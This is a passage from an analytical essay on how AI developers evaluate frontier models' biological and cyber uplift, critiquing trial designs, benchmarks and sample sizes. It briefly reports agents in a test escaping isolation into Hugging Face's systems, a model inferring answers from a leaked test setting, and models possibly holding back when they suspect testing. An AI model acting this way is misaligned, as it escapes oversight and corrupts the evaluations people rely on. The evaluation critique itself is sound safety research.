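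This is a sensible way to avoid the dilemma, since the experts can recognise a dangerous answer without writing it into a test. But short, naive prompts can only detect a model at stage 4. Sonnet 3.5 would easily have appeared safe in such a test, yet it did well when someone who knew the subject kept asking questions. The result is therefore fairly reassuring about novices but much less so about experts, the users OpenAI's Critical threshold for new biological threats mainly concerns. The same two experts could have spent a second session questioning the model as specialists would.

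### Dyno's two tasks

Anthropic tests models on private data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In one task, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement, but isn't told what was measured. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Neither the sequences nor the objective has been published, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

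The prediction score is a rank correlation. For *n* sequences, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a sequence's predicted rank and its true rank, assuming that no two sequences tie. A perfect ordering scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The design score is the true measurement for the best sequence that the model proposes.

Since 2018, Dyno has given this task to 57 people, who each had two to three hours. According to Anthropic, they came from the top of the US job market for people who combine biology with machine learning. Claude Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, and its average design score was higher than those of 75% of the participants. Its average prediction score was higher than those of 90%, and one attempt beat the best human.

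That single attempt is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the model had done no better than eight more people from the same group, one of its attempts would have had the best of all 65 scores about 12% of the time. The averages are more convincing, and they support Anthropic's conclusion that the model matches top performers on short design problems of this kind. They also continue a trend, since Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April as the first model to nearly match leading experts on the task.

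The model might have done even better with a larger budget. It had a graphics processor, two hours for running its tools, and an allowance of one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic now charges $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so that allowance would cost at most $40, while two or three hours of a top specialist's time would cost several hundred dollars. A well-funded team, like the one described in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, could easily pay for more.

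Anthropic also ran a version in which it gave the model a larger budget of 24 hours and two million tokens, along with eight earlier reports on the task and their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because Anthropic changed the budget and the reading material together, we can't tell which caused the improvement. Running the original task with budgets such as one, four and sixteen million tokens would show the effect of the budget alone. If scores were still rising at the highest budget, the published figure would be an underestimate.

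The other task involves a harmless virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. Dyno supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell, and the model had to estimate the probability that each would assemble properly. It had no internet access and could submit answers only once. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen working variant above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 50%.

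Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with a simple application of ESM-2, a program trained specifically on proteins. Mythos 5.1 beat ESM-2 without specialised software or extra training data, and did better than any other model that Anthropic tested. It did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in two other versions of the task, where the models could train on public data about a related virus. There is no human baseline, so it isn't clear how a specialist would have done.

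Both tasks protect well against memorisation because their data are new, but they are less novel than the word "unpublished" suggests. Fitting a statistical model to measurements and using it to choose the next sequence is an established method. Success therefore shows that the language model can apply a known method to data it has never encountered, but not that it could invent a method. Anthropic describes both tasks as "necessary but insufficient" indicators, which seems right.

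Neither task measures uplift, because nobody worked with the model. The 57 people aren't a proper comparison group for a trial held today, because the software available to them must have changed a good deal since 2018. Researchers could easily turn the RNA task into an uplift trial by recruiting new participants and letting a random half use the model. Adding a matched task with published data would then let them estimate the uplift gap.

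### Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench

OpenAI has two exploratory tests meant to come closer to measuring help with new ideas. One of them, Bio-Probe, tests whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had done the work in 2025 or 2026 and hadn't yet made it public. The model is given a description of each experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. A research team could save a lot of time by using a model that was good at this to choose which ideas to try first.

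Bio-Probe avoids the main problem with mirror bacteria, which is having only one discovery to test, but its 21 results are still very few. If each result settled one hypothesis and half of the hypotheses were correct, someone tossing a coin would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time, so a model would need at least 15 to stand out clearly from guessing. If most of the academics' hypotheses were correct, which is likely when experienced people choose what to test, a model could do well by predicting that every hypothesis was correct. A fair test would compare the model with that strategy and with the predictions of scientists from the same field who haven't heard about the results.

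The results will also become public within a year or two, and OpenAI will then have to replace them, which is manageable. Asking 30 laboratories a year for a few harmless results each would provide a much larger test, and every batch could include some questions about older techniques for comparison.

EUREKA-Bench requires the model to develop and implement a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology, such as estimating how stable a protein is. One score measures how accurately the method predicts results the model hasn't seen, and a separate grade measures how new the approach is. Turner quotes OpenAI's reasoning that scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. His post describes the design of both tests but gives no scores for either.

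Scoring accuracy and novelty separately is a good idea, as long as the results also include the share of answers that are both accurate and novel. Suppose one model gives ten answers, of which five are accurate but standard and five are original but inaccurate. Another model gives five answers that are both accurate and original, and five that are neither. Both models score 50% for accuracy and 50% for novelty, but only the second has invented anything that works.

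### Protein design

Protein design provides some of the strongest evidence that models can produce useful new things. A common goal is to design a binder, a new protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. On a 24-hour binder design task, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

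The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an earlier test in which Mythos 5 designed proteins without human help. The model chose where on each target the new protein should attach, ran the design software and fixed its own errors. It produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets and matched or beat experienced human operators.

A binder that the model designs is new by definition, but the task had a clear goal and an accepted way to tell good designs from bad ones, and specialised software did much of the searching. The same conditions helped models on Dyno's tasks. The newness of the object seems to offer little protection when a team already knows what it wants and can measure whether it has succeeded. Deciding what is worth trying is a different skill, and companies still depend on human judges to test it.

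### The catastrophic-scenario trial

Anthropic asked ten biologists with the same kind of background as those in its protocol trial to write a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. They could use Mythos Preview, with web search, for up to 16 hours. Several outside experts then graded each plan. Anthropic had decided to count the result as notable if even one plan met three conditions: the graders thought the model had helped substantially, they believed someone could carry out the plan, and the results stood out from those of earlier models.

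No plan met this standard, and the experts found technical gaps in even the best. The graders also saw that when participants proposed ideas that couldn't work, the model sometimes elaborated on them without questioning the premise. They judged the results to be about the same as those with earlier models.

Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but does not mention a group that worked without the model. The graders had to estimate how much the model had helped by reading the finished plans, which is very hard. Ten people are also too few to rule out occasional successes. If one such biologist in 20 could produce a workable plan with the model, a trial of ten would include none of them about 60% of the time. Rare successes matter more here than in a trial of established methods, since one new weapon would be enough for a catastrophe.

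The requirement that results stand out from those of earlier models is also questionable, because several small improvements would pass unnoticed, as with the downloadable models discussed above.

### Expert ratings

More than a dozen experts also questioned Mythos Preview about every stage of weapons development and rated its help on Anthropic's usual scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic had announced that it would treat ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a sign of possible CB-2 ability. Nobody gave a 4, and only two biology experts gave a 3. The median was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time.

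The evidence is fairly good for that panel. If 13 experts took part and none gave a 4, probably fewer than about 21% of similar experts would give one, well short of a third. But the experts might all share a blind spot, which a larger panel wouldn't correct.

Mythos 5.1 got similar ratings in September. The median from biology experts was again 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Of three chemists, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. None gave it a 4, the top rating, but that is weak evidence from so few people. If a third of all such chemists would give a 4, a panel of three would still include none of them about 30% of the time. Anthropic could improve its chemistry assessment more by recruiting ten more chemists than by adding another automated test.

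The two exercises also gave conflicting impressions of who benefits most. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently said it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may just be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. The tests of Mythos 5.1 support this caution, because users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward. Users got assurances from it that practical obstacles didn't matter, and these stopped only when someone objected. Some of its figures also turned out to be guesses.

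This fits the earlier argument that a user's own ability matters most with unpublished methods, but nobody has tested that argument by giving novices and experts the same unpublished problem.

Anthropic came closest to testing help with unpublished methods when it asked scientists from its fellowship programme to try to design a new or enhanced agent. The model contributed substantially to the design, criticised weak ideas and helped the scientists separate good options from bad. But reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the scientists had to rely on their own knowledge to ask useful questions.

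### The tabletop exercise

Anthropic and an outside organisation, Frontier Design Group, also ran a defensive exercise for Mythos 5.1. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to develop a strategy for making crops resistant to a hypothetical engineered disease. Two specialised in plant diseases, and three were general microbiologists. If the model could replace a specialist, the generalists should have done about as well as the specialists.

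The specialist teams scored only slightly higher than the generalist teams, and the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

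This clever design uses a harmless task to study whether a model can replace rare experts. But five teams are too few to establish much. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, that would happen by chance one time in ten. No team worked without the model, so we don't know how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it. It may have been small to begin with. Adding five specialist teams and five generalist teams without the model would make the exercise far more useful. Participants' opinions about what they could have done without the model can't replace that comparison.

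The specialists' one clear advantage was noticing that several resistance genes acting on connected pathways would involve a trade-off, which the model hadn't mentioned. A generalist who doesn't know about a problem has no reason to ask about it.

### Anthropic's reasons for denying CB-2

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't substitute for rare specialists, partly because it rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new, although it reliably recombined and extended published work. Both specialists and generalists reported that it didn't supply ideas they lacked. It also tended to return to the same design however they phrased the request. When it did go beyond the literature, they needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation.

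The other reasons concern judgment and accuracy. The model built on whatever the user proposed instead of challenging it, and it did not account for how errors accumulate over a long project. It sometimes misreported what published papers had found, and it produced plans that ignored limits on space or staff. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

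Anthropic says better prompts and software partly fixed these failings, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the claim that the model has few new ideas, and Anthropic's publicity makes that claim harder to accept. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it described the model as the first to consistently produce novel and convincing scientific hypotheses. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of its Opus models about 80% of the time. The Decoder reported that an independent study supported one of Mythos 5's hypotheses, about how a bacterial protein works.

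The two statements don't quite contradict each other. Hypotheses can beat an older model's 80% of the time without being very original, and a good idea about one protein is far from a complete plan for a weapon. The weapons tests also mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. Still, a company shouldn't advertise a model's new ideas in one document and rely on their absence in another without explaining the difference. It could settle the question by having the same judges rate harmless and weapons-related ideas from people and from a single version of the model, without telling them the source of each idea.

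The verdict on Mythos 5.1 is probably correct. OpenAI's two experts later found a similar weakness in its own GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of the plans or ratings described above is evidence against the verdict. But a model below the threshold may still help expert teams a good deal. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading of the wording then in force, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams significant help by making them more productive.

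### Whether the judges can recognise a good new idea

Expert ratings are reliable only if experts can tell which new ideas would work, and they may not be able to. The 43 scientists who wrote the papers warning about mirror bacteria all initially doubted that the bacteria could flourish in the wild. If a model had proposed the idea a few years earlier, a panel of such experts might well have given it a low rating for feasibility. A model with good new ideas could therefore get the same rating as a model with bad ones.

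Testers can measure this problem by having the judges rate harmless plans whose outcomes are known privately, such as the unpublished experiments in Bio-Probe. If the judges' feasibility ratings predict which experiments worked, their ratings of the model's plans deserve more trust. Otherwise, a low rating is only weak evidence that a plan would fail.

The model may also hold back during a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two versions of Anthropic's November model more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testers can look for suspicious patterns of wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, but when they ask for new ideas, it is much harder to notice that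 the model could have given a better one.

### The November exercise

Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Mythos 5.2, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card's results. A team of experts on these viruses submitted the highest-rated report, but no report so far, with any model, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The card describes the model as very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging novelty. The model tended to overestimate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

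The graders estimated that producing the same reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Participants had 16 hours, or two working days, so the 15-day estimate implies a speed-up of about 7.5 times. That figure depends on guesses about work that nobody did. The speed-up is also less impressive because the resulting plans probably wouldn't work, though it would matter much more to a team with the expertise to repair them.

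Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed the verdict. He also doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden change in advance. The first problem is easy to fix. Anthropic set a clear standard for expert ratings in April and could do the same for feasibility. For instance, it could treat a single plan that most graders rate 7 out of 10 as a sign of CB-2 ability. It should choose the number before testing the next model and publish it with the graders' record on harmless experiments.

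## How known and new attacks compare in computer security

Testers can compare old and new software flaws much more cleanly than old and new laboratory methods. They can run an attack on an isolated copy of the software and have a program check whether it succeeded, whereas experts who grade a biological plan have to guess whether it would work. Software makers and public databases also record when each flaw became known.

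A *disclosed flaw* is one that someone has described publicly, usually after the software's maker has prepared a fix. A *zero-day* is a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. Flaws disclosed after a model's training data ended are especially useful for testing because the tester knows the answer and the model can't have memorised it, as with the mirror bacteria report in Esvelt's experiment.

Automatic checks still make mistakes. SEC-Bench Pro, a public test built around 183 security flaws, comes with a grading program meant to confirm that a model found the intended flaw. OpenAI discovered that the program often couldn't confirm this, and added a second check in which an AI agent reviews the model's work.

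Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. It now uses a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run.

### The 2024 experiments

The best-known early comparison is *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024). They tested GPT-4 on 15 disclosed flaws, mostly in websites and open-source software. It exploited 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw, but only 7% (one flaw) without the descriptions.

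The flaws were the same both times, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. GPT-4 could use a flaw once it was told about it, but could rarely find one itself. Later that year, some of the same researchers reported that a team of agents did much better than a single agent on flaws that none of the agents had been told about.

The 7% figure is now out of date, since models find unknown flaws in far better protected software. But the design is still worth copying, because testers can measure how much a model's success depends on the description by withholding it in half of the runs.

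### Testing GPT-6 Astra on recent flaws

OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which has 41 disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and the maker's fix, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and exploited that one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these, according to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

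It would be easy to conclude that Astra is less than half as good with new flaws as with old ones. The two scores measure different things, though. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. The 39.0% appears to be an average over attempts, because with 20 flaws and one attempt at each, the score would have to be a multiple of 5%. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw, the share of flaws that it would exploit at least once in five attempts is

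$$1-(1-0.39)^5 \approx 0.92$$

If it instead succeeded every time on some flaws and never on the others, five attempts would still give 39%. The figure to compare with 100% could therefore be anywhere from 39% to 92%.

The newer test is harder in other ways. Astra had to succeed against official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a full attack. With only 20 flaws, chance alone could move the score by about 20 points in either direction.

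Astra's other results don't show a consistent drop on unfamiliar material.

| Test | What the model works on | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 disclosed flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | 869 tasks with disclosed flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 tasks, all but one with zero-days | 45.5% | 4.5% |
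| SRE-Bench | 262 tasks on privately written programs | 88.0% | 55.9% |

ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, and Astra's score on its disclosed flaws is close to its score on the recent ones. On Sandbox Bench, where nearly all the flaws are zero-days, Astra scored slightly higher than on either set. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. None of the programs could have been in any model's training data, yet Astra solved 88% of the tasks on the first try and 99.2% within four tries. The tests involve different software and kinds of work, so these figures can't establish that newness has no effect, but they make it doubtful that newness explains most of the fall from 100% to 39%.

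OpenAI could measure the effect fairly easily by repeating the test on the 41 older flaws with the same number of attempts, limits and scoring as the newer test.

Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, scored 5.5% on the recent flaws when each attempt was limited to 300 turns. With fewer restrictions it scored 11.5%, which reduces Astra's lead from about seven times Sol's score to a little over three times. Test organisers measuring how fast models are improving on new flaws should therefore check whether the older model ran out of turns.

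There is less evidence about Anthropic's models. OpenAI lists 30.4% on ExploitGym for Mythos 5.1, almost the same as Sol's score, and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 70% on ExploitBench. OpenAI gives no result for any Claude model on the June–August flaws, so these figures can't show whether Anthropic's models have more trouble with new flaws than old ones.

### Zero-days and the Critical rating

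Astra found and used two zero-days during the test on recent flaws, although the test didn't require any. These and the flaw it recalled on ExploitBench show why testers need to record which flaw a model used. Otherwise they may count a success with an old or unknown flaw as a success with a recent one.

OpenAI wrote on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. The company confirmed the rating on September 1. The most important evidence came from tests in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research.

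Astra compromised a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers and withheld the products' names.

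Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, got more mixed results. Its FrontierCyber test sets goals on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser component and an up-to-date mobile device. But it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

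Seven failures aren't much reassurance, since a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular also ran its tests without access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI let Astra search the web and use up to 64 helper agents.

OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but its published examples of success against hardened targets are one browser and one operating system, so the rating involves some extrapolation. The rating still seems right, because a single browser or operating system can run on very many computers, and a developer that waited for a long list of successes would apply its safeguards too late.

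### What attackers have been doing

Real attacks have mostly been much simpler. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on attacks by AI agents under the title *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The attackers were using tools that began as legitimate software for testing a company's defences, often combined with open models, which kept costs low. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that, according to the NCSC, these tools were finding default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, rather than exploiting new or even known flaws.

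These attacks are therefore even less novel than attacks on disclosed flaws. The main change was speed. Weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

This differs somewhat from the NCSC's 2025 prediction that AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners hadn't installed the available fixes. The agency correctly expected more attacks using old weaknesses, but many of the attackers didn't need a software flaw.

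The NCSC published its annual review on November 3. According to techUK's summary, *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, none of the AI use that the agency observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. This is good evidence about the past year, but it has three limits.

The review covers the period up to August 31, three days before OpenAI released Astra. Its finding concerns new *classes* of attack, so an attacker who used AI to find a zero-day and then exploited it in a familiar way wouldn't contradict it. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, but one of these, exploiting internet-facing applications, could involve either an old flaw or a new one. Investigators are also more likely to notice a fast, noisy attack than a careful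 one that uses a flaw nobody else knows about.

On December 1, a week after its advice on familiar weaknesses, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no planted flaw.

The two publications are compatible, because one describes what attackers do and the other what the best models can do. Astra needed 41 hours in total to break into the official version of the browser, while an automated tool can try a list of common passwords in minutes. Attackers have little reason to use the harder method while the easy one works. The strongest models are also harder for attackers to use. OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses even to write a demonstration attack for a flaw, and the attackers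 the NCSC described often relied on open models.

Defenders also learn of some new flaws before attackers do. In late October, governments and companies rushed to install updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on, according to *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. Once the maker announces a fix, though, the zero-day becomes a disclosed flaw, and attackers who could never have found it themselves can use it against anyone who is slow to update.

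It is unclear how long the restrictions on access will help. By May 2026, Australia's cyber security agency was warning that cheap open models could reproduce many of Claude Mythos's discoveries, and that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would be many months behind (quoted in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*). Reproducing a discovery may be much easier than making it, since researchers already know which software contains a flaw. Even so, the fact that attacks seen so far have not used new flaws is only weak evidence that future attacks won't.

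### Capability and uplift

Nearly all of these tests measure a model working alone, so they show capability rather than uplift. OpenAI notes that people who search for flaws with AI usually guide the model, suggesting where to look and steering it away from dead ends. Its experts deliberately gave no such guidance. An uplift trial would give security researchers a mixture of disclosed and undisclosed flaws and let a randomly chosen half of the researchers use the model.

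For novices, the difference between capability and uplift is smaller in computer security than in biology. If a model can complete an attack from a single instruction, a person with access to it who could have achieved nothing alone can succeed nearly as often as the model does. Experts already find zero-days without AI, and none of these figures show how many more they would find with it.

### What biologists can copy

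Testers in biology can also use dated questions and fresh private data, as OpenAI does in Bio-Probe. In another biology test, OpenAI gives the model unpublished laboratory measurements for about half of 411 variants of a well-studied human protein and asks it to predict the rest. The best predictions from Astra and a related model without the usual refusals explained 40% of the variation, below the 60% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign.

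Two of OpenAI's other tests allow a rough comparison between published and private laboratory procedures. Both require the model to work out why an experiment failed. Astra scored 41% on procedures from the published literature and 48% on procedures that scientists had written down from their own work and that aren't available online. Strong human experts did the opposite, with 54% on the published procedures and 36% on the private ones. (These are the scores that OpenAI uses to represent an expert who does better than 80% of the others.)

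So private material isn't necessarily harder for a model than for people. But a private procedure can be a personal version of a very old technique, and different people wrote the two sets of questions. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Astra's scores rise to 45% and 63% if every refusal counts as correct.

A test that uses fresh data can still reveal the answer. In an older OpenAI test, models had to pick out which proteins in a group of five would attach to a target, without being told that only one would. Some early versions of Astra worked this out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test. Reading the transcripts, as OpenAI did, is the best way to catch such leaks.

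Difficulty ratings in computer security can be unreliable. Irregular sorted its challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Biologists' ratings could be just as unreliable, which is a good reason to check them against people's success rates.

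Feedback is much faster in computer security than in biology. A model that attacks software gets a result almost at once and can quickly discard hundreds of failed ideas. Poor judgment about which idea to try first matters much less there than in a laboratory, where one attempt may take weeks and may fail because of clumsy handling. Anthropic's reviewers found this kind of poor judgment in Mythos 5.1's biological plans. Astra's success with zero-days is therefore weak evidence that a similar model could help somebody develop a new biological agent.

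## How to design one trial that compares old and new methods

No published trial appears to have varied both people's access to a model and the age of the method they used, so all the evidence on the uplift gap is indirect. OpenAI's 2024 trial had a similar design, but it compared experts with students instead of old methods with new ones, giving GPT-4 to half of each group. Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of biology tasks and Gupta and colleagues covered four classes of weapon, but neither team reported results by the age of the method.

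A trial can measure the gap directly by crossing access to a model with the age of the method. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) describes a trial that used this common design to study two ways of teaching people to respond to others with empathy. Participants had an AI coach, a video lesson, both or neither, so the researchers could test whether the coach's effect depended on the video.

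### The crossed design

Suppose the goal is to find out whether a fish fillet sold as cod really is cod. The organisers ask some people to plan the test using a method that laboratories have used for decades, and others to plan it using a method published in the last five years. In each case, half have the internet and a model, and half have only the internet. The organisers repeat this with many other harmless goals, each with an established and a recent method matched as described earlier. These invented results serve as an example throughout the section:

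| | Internet only | Internet and model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Established methods** | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| **Recent methods** | 5% | 25% | 20 points |

The uplift gap is a difference between two differences. If *p* is the success rate, *R* and *E* stand for recent and established methods, and *M* and *I* stand for the model and the internet alone, it is

$$\text{uplift gap} = (p_{RM} - p_{RI}) - (p_{EM} - p_{EI})$$

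Here it is (25 − 5) − (30 − 20), or +10 points.

Participants are randomly assigned to get the model or not, so each of the two uplifts is an effect of the model. The gap between the uplifts may not be an effect of the methods' age, though. If the recent methods also tend to have longer instructions or cheaper kits, those differences could produce the gap, so the reliability of the comparison depends on how closely the old and new methods are matched on other features.

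Researchers often test the same question with a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of success:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 R + \beta_3 (M \times R)$$

In this equation, *M* is 1 for people with the model and 0 for the others, and *R* is 1 for recent methods and 0 for established ones. The last term is the interaction. If β₃ is zero, the model multiplies the odds of success by the same amount for both kinds of method. In the example, it multiplies them by 1.71 for established methods and by 6.33 for recent ones. The ratio of the second number to the first is 3.7, which equals *e* to the power of β₃.

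*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a test of this kind. Active Site checked whether how much the model helped people grow cells depended on their earlier experience with language models, and found no clear sign that it did (*p* = 0.12). But with 153 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### When points and ratios disagree

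The formula measures the gap in percentage points and the regression measures it as a ratio of odds. They can give opposite answers, as they do if success on recent methods rises from 2% to 6% instead:

| | Internet only | With model | Gain in points | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Established methods** | 20% | 30% | 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| **Recent methods** | 2% | 6% | 4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

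The uplift gap is −6 points, so the model adds fewer successes on recent methods than on established ones. Yet it triples the success rate on recent methods and raises the rate on established ones by only half. Enrolling more people won't settle which kind of method the model helps with more, because a trial with 2,000 people in each of the four groups would probably find both results statistically significant, and the organisers could truthfully announce either one.

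Percentage points are still the better main measure for a safety trial. If 1,000 people tried each kind of method, the model would add 100 successes on established methods and 40 on recent ones.

Still, a decent argument for ratios is that real attackers may do much worse than trial participants, who have a clear goal and working equipment. If attackers succeed with a recent method once in 1,000 attempts, a model is unlikely to add 4 percentage points to that rate, but it might triple it. But nobody has shown that ratios measured in trials hold in real attacks. The organisers should therefore name percentage points as the main measure in advance and publish all four success rates, so that readers can calculate whichever ratio they prefer.

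### How many people the trial needs

Organisers usually want 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the trial would detect a true gap of the expected size four times out of five, and would report a gap by luck only once in 20 trials if there were none. If each person does one task, the number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \sum p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the expected gap and the sum covers the four groups. With the success rates in the main example, the sum is 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.0475 + 0.1875 = 0.605. The gap is 0.10, so *n* is about 475, or 1,900 people in all.

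Testing whether the model helps at all takes far fewer people. Its uplift, averaged over old and new methods, is 15 points, and about 210 people would be enough to detect that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that testing an interaction takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect, if the two effects are equally large. Here the interaction, which is the gap in uplift between old and new methods, is smaller than the average uplift, so testing it takes nine times as many people.

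Few uplift trials have been close to this size. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 110 people doing one task each, a trial could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 40 points or more.

The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, because early false positives could set a bad precedent in a young field. This would raise the total to about 3,220. The worry is reasonable for productivity research, but in a safety trial a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm, so keeping the 5% level and publishing the confidence interval seems better.

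Testing the ratio of odds instead would take only about 690 people, because the ratio in the example is large. The smaller sample isn't a good reason to switch measures, because the estimate would depend heavily on the roughly nine people who succeed at recent methods without a model. If twelve succeeded instead of nine, the ratio would fall by about a quarter.

### Giving each person several tasks

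The organisers need to recruit far fewer people if each person does tasks with both old and new methods. Somebody who is generally capable will tend to do well on both, so subtracting one result from the other removes part of the variation between people. The amount removed depends on how strongly the two results correlate across people.

| What each person does | Correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
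| One task | – | 1,900 |
| One established and one recent task | 0 | 950 |
| One established and one recent task | 0.2 | 770 |
| One established and one recent task | 0.4 | 590 |
| Four established and four recent tasks | 0.2 | 200 |

The trial needs fewer people mostly because each person produces more results. The amount of work falls much less, since 200 people doing eight tasks each still complete 1,600 tasks. But recruiting people is often harder than running the tasks.

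These numbers leave out the differences between methods. Suppose the gap averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points across pairs of methods. A trial that used only the cod test could measure the gap for that test precisely and still be badly wrong about recent methods in general. With fewer than 18 pairs, no number of participants would give the trial 80% power. With 40 pairs, it would need about 360 people instead of the 200 in the last row. A trial of this size, with each person doing eight tasks drawn from the 40 pairs, looks feasible if the tasks are done at a desk.

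Each person can also work both with and without the model. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a trial in which 101 doctors each answered six medical cases under changing conditions, producing 606 scored answers. This design works well for short, separate cases. It is riskier when people are learning methods, because they keep what they learned from the model after they lose access to it. It is safer to fix each person's access for the whole trial and vary only the methods.

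### Recruiting novices and experts

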